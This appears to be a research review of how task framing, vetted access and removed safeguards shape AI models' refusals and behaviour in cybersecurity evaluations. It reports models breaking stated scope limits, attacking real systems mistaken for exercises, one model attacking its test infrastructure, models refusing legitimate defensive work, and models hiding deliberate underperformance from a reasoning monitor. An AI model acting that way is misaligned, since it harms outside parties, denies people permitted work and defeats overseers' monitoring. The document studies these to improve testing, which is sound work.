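These answers may not reflect what the models believed while they worked. The researchers asked only after the run whether the site was real, and such a direct question can raise a doubt that the model didn't have before. AISI had similar trouble with a test in which models took 19 actions against real outside parties. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

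In the hard tier, seven of the eight models looked at the target before deciding in at least 91% of runs. The instructions had told them to explore the site first, so these high awareness scores may mostly reflect following instructions rather than caution.

The researchers also asked the models to explain why they had gone ahead. In the hard tier, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose, although the instructions mentioned none. Claude models often added that the user should disregard the help if the work was unauthorized. Claude Opus 4.5 apologized and asked for documents proving permission, which the researchers note a user could easily forge. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behavior, because a model asked to justify a completed task can give plausible reasons whether or not they affected its decision. A more telling detail in the transcripts is that Gemini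 models, after finding a vulnerability on what appeared to be a production site, went on to search for a flag as if they were still playing a game.

### Inspecting the target before deciding

Jones and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the user's request and too little on the target system. They propose that an agent first inspect the target, including its security certificates and page content, to work out what kind of system it is, and only then decide whether to help.

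The decision then depends on the target's class: green for obvious fakes (always help), red for government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems (always refuse), and yellow for everything else. The researchers chose the red class because attacks on these systems could injure people or disrupt society, and they present the list as a starting point for discussion.

Inspection would prevent the easy-tier mistakes, because an agent that loaded the page would find a dummy. It helps less with yellow targets, where the agent needs to know whether the user has permission, because a company's website looks the same whether the user is an employee testing it or an attacker. In one example from the paper, a user who claims to be a website's security engineer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test a new login system. Claude Code refuses because it can't verify the claim. The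 researchers consider the refusal correct because they had imagined a malicious user, but a real engineer who sent the same message would presumably get the same answer. They acknowledge that agents that refuse all such work would soon be useless to security professionals, but they offer no way to verify permission.

Requests in the red class are refused no matter who makes them, even a hospital's own security staff, so the question of permission doesn't arise. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to an attack in July 2026. The company switched to models it could run itself.

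Getting Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether its target was real would not have been enough, because it usually recognised the medium-tier sites as real and still never refused. Developers would also have to train models to act on what they find. And if an address can mislead a model about a site it has already loaded, models need to get much better at inspecting targets.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes a rival approach, judging requests by their technical content, which would make the target's address irrelevant. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a company summary of that proposal, notes that users can get around many current policies by splitting a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Inspecting the target has a similar gap, because an agent that only writes an exploit for someone else to use may never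 see a target. A policy could combine the two approaches by judging code that the agent hands over by its content and actions that the agent takes itself by their target.

The benchmark can't show which approach is better. All of its realistic sites belong to the red class, where refusing is always the right answer, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate. The benchmark has no yellow targets, although most security work falls into that class.

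### Results for newer models

As of November 2026, no comparable figures appear to exist for models released since mid-2026. Several newer tests count refusals, but they hold the framing constant or vary something else.

Saebo and colleagues come closest to a matched design, but they vary how far the request goes towards an attack. For each of 430 tasks, they ask a model to explain a vulnerability, then to demonstrate it, and finally to build a working exploit, with a new session for each request. Explanations count as safe and exploits as risky. Demonstrations count as one or the other depending on how much work three security experts thought would remain to turn them into an attack. In 82% of pairs of expert ratings, both ratings fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62%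 of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused. Models also differed in how they responded to information about the user, but the study's main results concern the content of the request.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find vulnerabilities in real Android apps running on contained test systems. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42%, even though the testers had Anthropic's verified access for security work. The available transcripts for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2 contained no refusals. When the agents had no source code, Opus 4.8 refused 35% of runs that called for a malicious app on the victim's phone, but only 4% of those that called for an attack through an ordinary user account. Under the same conditions, Opus 5 refused 46% and 44%, respectively.

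Comparing these results with the puzzle results doesn't show how real apps affect refusals, because the tasks, the agent software, the type of account and the method of detecting refusals all differed between the two tests. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Opus 4.8 refused 5 of 117 runs on Cybench, about 4%, and its refusal rate on the real apps was about six times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, refusing 91% of its first runs on the puzzles and none of the available runs on the real apps.

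## How stated authorization, scope and purpose change refusals

An evaluator who wants to test a model on the bakery website has to describe the task somehow, and the description can affect whether the model attempts it. Evaluators commonly add one or more of four things to the bare technical request:

- the name of a competition, which tells the model that the target is a game;
- a claim of permission, which tells it that the owner has agreed to the test;
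- a purpose, such as finding the site's weaknesses before criminals do, which gives it a reason to help;
- a scope statement, which tells it what it may and may not touch.

The first three are meant to make the model less likely to refuse. A scope statement mainly protects other systems, but it can also make a request look like professional work. Evaluators sometimes leave it out, as in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. Little evidence shows whether these additions do what evaluators intend, and the studies of permission seem to contradict each other.

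### Naming a competition

Calling a task a game can change how a model works as well as whether it starts. *Invitations to Search* (2026) compares coding agents given different descriptions of their job. Agents working as software engineers left hidden files alone because searching them isn't part of writing code, while agents asked to solve a puzzle did search. The paper suggests that agents judge an action by whether it fits the task as they understand it, rather than by fixed rules.

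On the bakery site, a model that treats the task as a game might search the server for anything that looks like a flag and fail to find the missing check on order numbers. Its success rate could differ between framings even if it attempted every task in both.

The effect of a competition's name on refusals is less clear. Refusals on Cybench were rare after its researchers reworded the prompt, but the researchers had no matched comparison. The largest study of permission claims counts a competition's name as a sign of permission and links such signs to more refusals.

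### Permission claims in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 study by researchers at the data company Scale AI, covers 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. Of the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The researchers count every refusal as a mistake because the students had permission for their work.

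The researchers labeled the prompts using two keyword lists, one of attack vocabulary and one of words and phrases that they took as signals of authorization.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With an authorization signal | 21.8% |
| Without an authorization signal | 11.6% |
| Same tasks after removal of the authorization signal | 13.7% |
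| With attack vocabulary and an authorization signal | 50.0% |
| With attack vocabulary but no authorization signal | 28.7% |

The researchers suggest two reasons why mentioning permission might make a refusal more likely. It may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who claim permission are often trying to trick it.

The gap between 21.8% and 11.6% could also have arisen because students were more likely to explain themselves when asking for something that sounded dangerous. The kind of task made a large difference, with models refusing 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and none about analysing logs. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, the researchers rewrote prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

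The rewriting test may overstate how much rewriting reduced refusals. The paper describes rewriting the refused prompts, and if the researchers reran only those, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Models often change their answers to an identical prompt, so some refusals would probably have disappeared without rewriting. The paper does not report rerunning the refused prompts unchanged, which would have shown how many.

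These percentages are also based on few prompts. The overall refusal rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without a signal, so the published figures imply that only 5–6% of the prompts, or roughly 120 to 140, contained one. The drop after rewriting therefore amounts to about ten prompts. The 50% rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and an authorization signal comes from only about ten prompts.

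The keywords also don't reliably identify claims of permission. They include the names of competitions and the words "competition" and "defender", so the study may have counted a student's question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, as a claim of authorization. The study therefore can't separate the effect of claiming permission from the effect of naming a competition or mentioning a common security product.

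The refusal labels have problems too. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, including general warnings about misuse, so an answer that helped fully but added a caution could count as a refusal. They checked 200 answers by hand, and the automatic labels matched the human majority 80% of the time. The automatic method marked 50% of the sample as refusals, while people marked 35%. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. The comparison could still be misleading, because claims of permission might lead models to add more warnings without refusing more often. Both percentages are far above the 12.2% for the full dataset, which is hard to explain if the sample was random, as the paper says.

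The study's strength is that its prompts came from people doing real defensive work under pressure. It shows that 2024 models refused a noticeable share of legitimate requests, and it gives some reason to suspect that claiming permission made refusals more likely. The researchers warn that agents with a stated defensive role could have the same problem, but they didn't test any.

### A paired test outside security

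*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence of the same effect in law. The study tested four small open-weight chat models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. Each prompt was run both without an introduction and with one in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court. The competition study lacked this matched design.

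Three of the four models refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role. On average, the supreme court role raised refusals more than the defence lawyer role. For two models, claiming a legal role led to more refusals than a known type of jailbreak prompt did. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and adding one made little difference.

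The researchers then repeated the test with 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without an introduction and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for the supreme court. Gemma 4, which had refused more of the earlier prompts when the user claimed a legal role, refused almost none of the court paragraphs with or without the introduction. The supreme court introduction raised refusals by another model, Apertus, more in French (from 1.1% to 19.3%) than in German (from 0.8% to 2.5%).

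These results make it more plausible that the competition study found a real effect. They don't show how large the effect is for cyber tasks or for the largest models, and the variation between models, texts and languages suggests that no single figure would apply to all of them.

### Setting limits

Evaluators need to know whether models obey a scope statement as well as whether they trust it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested obedience with 30 tasks whose flags could be reached only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the model has an ordinary account on a company's helpdesk and is asked to recover a code from a ticket that the account can't open. The model could read the code by assigning the ticket to itself, but the scope statement forbids changing who owns a ticket, so a model that respects the limit has to stop without the code.

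The researchers ran eight models on each task, first without restrictions and then with a scope statement. Without restrictions, each model captured between 12.2% and 81.1% of the flags. With the scope statement, each model stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. The share of flags a model captured was a poor predictor of how often it stayed within the limits. Claude Opus 4.8 captured ten percentage points more of the flags than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the unrestricted runs, but it stayed within the limits 35.6 percentage points more often when given the scope statement.

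Any flag captured under a scope statement proves a violation, but a model can also break a limit without finding the flag. A judge model therefore read the records of the other runs and found 331 further violations in the 1,440 runs with limits. Human checks suggest that it missed few violations but sometimes counted runs that had stayed within scope, so the true number may be somewhat lower. The tasks also had no permitted solution, and Caldwell and colleagues expect fewer violations where a model can reach its goal within the rules.

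A scope statement can therefore lower a score without causing any refusals. A model that stops at a boundary has neither refused the task nor shown that it lacks the skill to finish. In many of the failed runs with limits, the model never said it was refusing. Counting captured flags would mix these runs with ordinary failures, and searching for apologies would miss them. Evaluators have to read what the model did, or design the task so that the model can complete it within the limits.

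The researchers wrote every scope statement both as a short informal message and as a formal document. The wording made no significant difference to how often the models broke the limits. This doesn't show whether a formal document makes models more willing to start a task, because the researchers presented the tasks as authorized work whether or not they set limits.

### Why the studies of permission disagree

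In the agent benchmark by Jones and colleagues, the reason models gave most often for going ahead was the stated scope and rules. The researchers conclude that including such details is a very effective way to get models to comply. This seems to contradict the competition study, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Single chat messages | Agents with tools |
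| Models | Three from 2024 | Eight newer models |
| Requests | Questions from defenders | Tests of websites for weaknesses |
| Statement of permission | Usually a word or phrase | A brief with scope and rules |
| Comparison without it | Other prompts and some rewrites | Toy pages only, so the target changed too |

The agent format can't fully explain why models comply, because models working as agents with tools refused up to 100% of the toy-page tasks when given a short instruction. Agents might still respond to a permission claim differently from chat models, since they can look at the target before deciding.

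The age of the models is also unlikely to explain everything. Gemma 4, a small model from 2026, refused more of the first set of prompts in the legal study when the user claimed authority. But developers may have trained the largest models since 2024 to handle claims of permission better. Nobody appears to have repeated the competition study with current versions of Claude or GPT.

The most likely explanation is the difference between a bare claim of permission and a detailed brief. Anyone can claim to have permission, and a person trying to misuse a model has an obvious reason to do so. A brief that sets limits looks more like a document from a real security job, and it rules out some actions. But it is no harder to forge, so a model that gives it more weight is responding to its style rather than to better evidence.

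The models' own explanations don't establish why they complied. Some of the weaker models in Jones and colleagues' test, including Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Flash, produced explanations that cited the professional role in their instructions as the reason. But the short instruction for the toy pages gave them the same role, and Nova 2 Lite refused 99% of those tasks and Gemini 3 Flash refused 70%.

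*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* also leaves open whether framing changes refusals, because all its agent runs used the same authorized framing. The study reports no refusals in those runs, but it counts only refusals that persisted after a second prompt, which the software sent if a model refused at the start.

A direct test would give the same models the same tasks with no mention of permission, with a bare claim of permission, and with a detailed brief. Running each version both as a chat request and as an agent task would show whether the format affects refusals. If bare claims raised refusals and detailed briefs lowered them, both sets of researchers would be right about the wording they studied.

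### Stated purpose and technical content

The evidence on purpose comes mainly from Linder and colleagues. They compared two identical requests with different introductions, and the models refused the one that opened with an openly malicious purpose. This shows that a bad purpose can cause a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that a good one prevents it. In another example, three leading models refused to help collect posts from a website that tried to block automated visitors, but agreed to an arguably much more dangerous request to gather stored credentials from a cloud account and erase the records of having done so.

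The researchers blame these inconsistencies on policies that rely on broad topics or stated intentions. They propose rating the technical content of a request on five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | Question | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could the attack do? | Negligible | Catastrophic |
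| Technical complexity | How much expertise would the answer provide? | None | That of an expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve someone's defences? | Negligible | Protection against many kinds of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often would honest users ask for this? | Almost never | Routinely |

The first three dimensions estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker. An answer is more dangerous if it does much of the work, the work needs rare skills, and the attack would be serious. When a request could contribute to several attacks, a developer can average the ratings or use the worst case. On the defensive side, a modest benefit counts for more if thousands of people ask for it every day. Technical complexity appears on both sides, because expert help also lets less experienced defenders do work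 they couldn't do alone.

The framework lets the developer set the final rule. One strict policy would allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues say this would block many legitimate requests, and they give more permissive alternatives that use all five ratings.

One comparison involves two requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a specialised network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but experts rated the network-device request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. Because these differences concern the task itself, a user can't change them by giving a different reason for the request.

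There is some evidence that experts' highest ratings can identify technical content that would help an attacker. Saebo and colleagues had security experts judge, on a four-point scale, how close a demonstration of a flaw came to a working attack, then asked two models to build the attack with and without the demonstration. With top-rated demonstrations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without them, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26, up from 21. With demonstrations rated one level lower, DeepSeek improved from 14 of 24 tasks to 17, and MiMo from 11 to 18. However, individual experts gave exactly the same rating only about half the time, and two closed models that complied with some risky requests were poor at telling high-risk demonstrations from low-risk ones.

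Judging requests by their content can still miss attacks split into harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this, citing GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example. They describe their framework as necessary but not sufficient, and call for additional systems that look across many requests. Splitting also defeats policies based on stated purpose, so it is a reason to add monitoring rather than return to trusting users' explanations.

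It seems wrong, though, to ignore stated purpose. A claim of good intentions is easy to make and proves little, but a user who announces a plan to rob someone has given the model useful information. A policy could disregard reassuring claims and still require refusal when a user admits to a harmful aim. Under such a policy, Linder and colleagues' malicious opening would justify a refusal, but it would remain unclear whether the models should also have refused the other version.

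The competition study argues for the opposite reform, that models should take permission into account because it is explicit and can be checked in real security work. The two positions are easier to combine if the evidence of permission comes from outside the prompt. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users access to more capabilities, which would let a developer check a customer's identity once and then disregard unsupported claims in individual messages.

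### Choosing and reporting a description

Since wording can move refusals in either direction, an evaluator should choose it before seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of attempting each of 20 tasks, whatever the wording. An evaluator who tries five wordings and reports only the one with the most attempts will report an attempt rate of about 63% on average. One who wants to show that the model is cautious can report the lowest rate instead, which will average about 37%.

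Evaluators measuring ability can reasonably search for the most effective description, provided they report how many versions they tried and confirm the result with new runs. Evaluators measuring willingness should report the results for every version, because the variation between them is part of the result. If a model attempts 20% of tasks under one reasonable description and 80% under another, the 50% average doesn't apply to all users.

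A practical set of prompts would have five versions: the bare technical request, and four others that each add one element to it, either a competition, a claim of permission, a purpose or a scope statement. A sixth could combine the elements as a professional brief would. The evaluator can enforce any necessary limits through the network itself, so that the versions without a scope statement are no more dangerous than the others. The same set can test a content-based refusal policy. If the policy works as intended, the attempt rate should stay about the same when only the claims about permission or purpose change.

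The published report can describe in general terms what each version contained, how long it was, and whether the software prompted the model again after a refusal. It should also give the attempt rate for each version. The exact wording is more sensitive, because a description that reliably lowers refusals would help people with bad intentions. The evaluator can share the wording privately with the model's developer and with other testers who need to repeat the work.

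## Testing models with refusals and filters removed

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do can test a version that doesn't refuse, instead of searching for wording that the model will accept. Developers keep such versions for internal use and sometimes switch off the filters around a model for outside testers they trust. Scores from these tests are hard to interpret unless the tester says exactly what the developer removed.

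### Three configurations and the questions they answer

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into the bakery website. In the released product, the developer's misuse classifiers or the model's safety training can stop the request. With the classifiers off, only the safety training can stop it. A helpful-only model lacks the usual training to refuse, so if it fails, the most likely reason is that it couldn't find the flaw.

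| Configuration | Misuse classifiers | Training to refuse | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | On | Kept | What can a user get done? |
| Classifiers off | Off | Kept | What will the model agree to do? |
| Helpful-only model | Usually off | Absent | What is the model able to do? |

OpenAI switches off its production safeguards to test how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Both figures are for the model alone, and a customer's request would also have to get past OpenAI's production classifiers.

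To measure how much each layer contributes, a developer also needs to test a fourth combination, the helpful-only model with the classifiers on. For example, a helpful-only model with no classifiers might solve 80 of 100 offensive tasks. Safety training alone might cut that to 40, and classifiers alone to 20. If the two layers worked independently, the released product would solve half of those 20, or 10. If it solved 18 instead, the classifiers would be blocking nearly everything the model refuses, and safety training would add little further protection. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

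SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested four versions of Astra: a pre-release model, a helpful-only one and two with safeguards. But OpenAI's summary gives most of the results for only one version, so readers can't use those results to work out the effect of each layer of safeguards.

Developers can also leave the classifiers running without letting them block anything. OpenAI did this in a test of whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. By counting how many of the model's attempts the classifiers flagged, a developer could learn about both the model and the product from the same test. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that count.

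### Who tests which version

Anthropic says it runs capability tests without its deployed safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. In the runs behind its July 2026 incidents, the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training, so the tests relied on the fictional scenario to get them to attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly tests models with their cyber classifiers switched off. Its *Incident Report*, on a test of seven models that went wrong that same month, explains that developers allow this because AISI is a trusted testing partner. The models had apparently kept their safety training, since AISI writes that it had not previously seen a clear need to tell models with "alignment training" to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access.

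The table compares a selection of cyber tests from 2026.

| Tester | Models | Test | Configuration | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal model | Capture-the-flag challenges | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training kept | Fictional scenario with a flag to find |
| AISI, April | Claude Mythos Preview | Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges | Not stated | Explicit direction to attack |
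| AISI, July | Seven models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Two cyber ranges | Cyber classifiers off, safety training apparently kept | Cybersecurity challenge |
| AISI, autumn | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy range | Public cyber safeguards off | An objective without hints |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | Access level for vetted defenders | Known flaw to turn into an exploit |
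| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sandbox Bench | Not stated | Puzzles in capture-the-flag style |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on a real browser and operating system in a laboratory | Not stated | A goal and the target's source code |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Three sets of offensive challenges | Not stated in OpenAI's summary | Isolated challenges, some on real software |

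None of these entries identifies the tested model as helpful-only. When testers state a configuration, they have removed or loosened the safeguards around the model, but the model itself may still be able to refuse. The task description can therefore affect the score even in tests meant to measure ability.

The configuration matters more for failures than for successes, because a refusal can lower a score but can't raise it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working exploits, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's announcement, published two days before the system card, labels Astra's results as reflecting Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* attributes the same score to tests without production safeguards. The two configurations aren't quite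 the same, since Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards, but refusals can't have lowered a perfect score.

The missing information matters more for Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 puzzles that OpenAI built around flaws in the kinds of software its internal systems use. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. OpenAI's description doesn't include the configuration or the number of refusals, so we can't tell how many of the other 21 puzzles Sol attempted. We also can't tell whether Sol attempted Zero Energy, which it failed. AISI had switched off the public safeguards, so those filters didn't block Sol, but the model itself may still have refused.

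The tested version may also differ from the one customers receive. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes the new system card, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after noticing they had become easier to jailbreak. Refusal rates measured before such a change may not apply to the released model, even if its skill is the same.

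Testers who remove safeguards have to replace the protection they provided. The July incidents occurred because models without classifiers could reach the internet. AISI ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

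### Refusals that remain

A model can still refuse when its classifiers are switched off. SecureBio gave Astra difficult virology questions with the production classifiers off, but Astra still refused some of them. SecureBio corrected the scores by leaving those questions out.

OpenAI handles refusals differently in its own biology tests. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%. OpenAI then counted the 16 refusals and incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the expert level of 80%. Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%, so it would probably have passed the expert level if it had answered all 60.

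The 90% figure is the highest score the model could have had if it had attempted every question. It is sensible for decisions about safeguards because it assumes the worst, but it is poor for comparing models, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than to greater ability.

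Helpful-only models may also refuse occasionally, because they have learned from text in which people turn down such requests. Testers therefore can't assume that every failure shows a lack of skill.

In a transcript, a model's refusal usually appears in its own words, as an objection or as general safety advice in place of the requested work. A classifier's block tends to be more abrupt. For example, one of OpenAI's systems can pause an answer partway through while a second check decides whether it is harmful, and then stop it. If answers break off like this in a run that is supposed to have no filters, the tester should check whether a filter is still on.

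### Weaker effort

A model that doesn't refuse may still hold back, for example by giving up on the bakery site with most of its budget unused. A tester can compare such runs with the same model's work on defensive tasks of similar difficulty. If the model tests several ideas when asked to repair the site but gives up after two commands when asked to break in, reluctance is a more likely cause than lack of skill.

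This comparison works only if the model's lack of effort is visible. OpenAI tested how well models could hide it by instructing Astra and Sol to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate AI monitor then checked the reasoning that the models had written before answering for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate errors.

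These tests show what Astra can do when asked, and are not evidence that it holds back on its own initiative. Telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored did not by itself make its underperformance harder to detect. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. A transcript with no signs of underperformance is therefore weak evidence that a model made a full effort.

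Outside testers may have even less information. OpenAI's interface is supposed to provide summaries of a model's reasoning, but when AISI ran Astra through long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Testers could still see from a model's commands that it had stopped early, but without the reasoning, it is harder to tell whether it had run out of ideas.

### Differences in skill

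A helpful-only model isn't simply the released model with its refusals deleted. The two may come from different stages of training, and training a model to refuse may change other habits as well. OpenAI gave both versions of Astra the same tests of biological prediction, with these results:

| Test | Safety-trained Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
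| Ability of coronaviruses to enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, the protein test. The differences are small enough that they may be due to chance, and they would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion, because both versions fell below its threshold for the most dangerous level of ability on all three tests. But they do show why a tester should run both versions where possible. OpenAI used the better protein result, which came from the safety-trained model. A developer that had tested only the helpful-only version would have underestimated Astra on that task.

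In transcripts, a difference in skill shows up as ordinary mistakes. The weaker version may misuse a tool, fail to use what it found an hour earlier or write code that doesn't run, while clearly still working toward the goal. The tester can confirm the cause by giving both versions harmless work that neither would refuse, such as repairing the bakery's missing check on order numbers. If the helpful-only version is also worse at this, its lower score on attacks may have nothing to do with refusals. If the two versions do equally well on repairs but differ on attacks, the tester should look again for reluctance.

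OpenAI makes a related check when outside specialists look for ways around its safeguards. It measures whether a jailbreak also reduces the model's skill, using ExploitBench for the cyber tests. A model that complies with a request for an attack but can no longer carry it out is less dangerous than its compliance alone would suggest.

### Why outside researchers rely on exercise framing

Most academics and independent testers can't get a lab to provide a helpful-only model or switch off its classifiers. They test the same product everyone else uses, and the task description is one of the few things they control. This is why Cybench reworded its prompt when models refused. Describing the task as an exercise is a rough substitute for the access that AISI gets by agreement.

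Capture-the-flag framing is only a rough substitute for removing refusals and filters, because a prompt's wording can't switch off a classifier and a model may work differently when the task is presented as a game. When an outside tester records a low score, it may reflect the model's ability, the filter or the prompt. A laboratory can repeat the test with the refusals or the filter removed, but an outside tester usually can't.

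Limited access also distorts comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without a provider's filter, but a closed model normally comes with its filters on. On Cybench, a filter stopped every Claude Fable 5 run, so the wide gap between Fable and DeepSeek v4 Flash reflected this difference in access at least as much as any difference in skill.

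Testing can change how a product responds partway through the test. OpenAI watches for accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits together or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and it may monitor them more closely, move them to a stricter setting or suspend them. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. An academic who runs several hundred attack puzzles from one account could plausibly trigger this response and record more refusals in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Putting the puzzles in random order would keep this change from looking like an effect of framing, but the overall refusal rate would still be higher than an ordinary user would see.

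### What vetted access changes

Some developers offer a less restricted version of their product to security professionals who prove their identity. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, organisations apply for their teams and individuals verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI restricts access for high-risk organisations and places, and continues to monitor those it admits.

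OpenAI compared the share of tasks that each of its models completed under standard and Daybreak Blue access, using the same kinds of work for both.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

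With standard access, Astra completed slightly less of both kinds of work than the older and less capable Sol, but with Daybreak Blue it completed more. An outsider who tested only the standard product might have concluded that the offensive capability of OpenAI's models had stalled. The Daybreak Blue result also shows that Astra can do at least 92% of the exploit-writing tasks, so safeguards caused nearly all of its shortfall on them under standard access.

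These results make it more believable that verification caused much of the rise in Sol's Cybench score between the two rounds of *Beyond Success Rate*, although the tasks were different.

Vetted access still falls well short of a helpful-only model. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's intended scope. Verification also doesn't always end refusals on legitimate research, as MobileCybench found with Claude Opus 5. Researchers with vetted accounts therefore have to count refusals as carefully as those without, and should report their access level with the score.

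Verifying a user establishes who they are, but not whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. A verified professional could use the model to attack a company that never hired them, or a thief could take over the professional's account. OpenAI lists both work outside an approved scope and stolen accounts among the risks it has to guard against. A model used through a vetted account therefore still has to judge whether to attack a given system, and fewer safeguards remain if it judges wrongly.

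## When a model misjudges whether its target is real

A task description may present the target as a game, but an agent also sees the target and can judge for itself whether it is real. In 2026 several models judged wrongly and broke into working systems that they described as parts of an exercise. One model recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic later reran parts of its own incidents with the evidence changed, and the results partly show how far the exercise framing was to blame.

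### Evaluation awareness and its reverse

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognising, or believing, that someone is testing it. The reverse error is to take a real system for part of a test. For the bakery website, there are four possibilities:

| | Model takes the site for a test | Model takes the site for a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| The site is a test | Evaluation awareness: the result may not carry over to real targets | The test works as intended, though the model may refuse harmless work |
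| The site is a real shop | The model may harm real people while treating the job as a game | The model decides with the right facts |

Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects a grader, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt.

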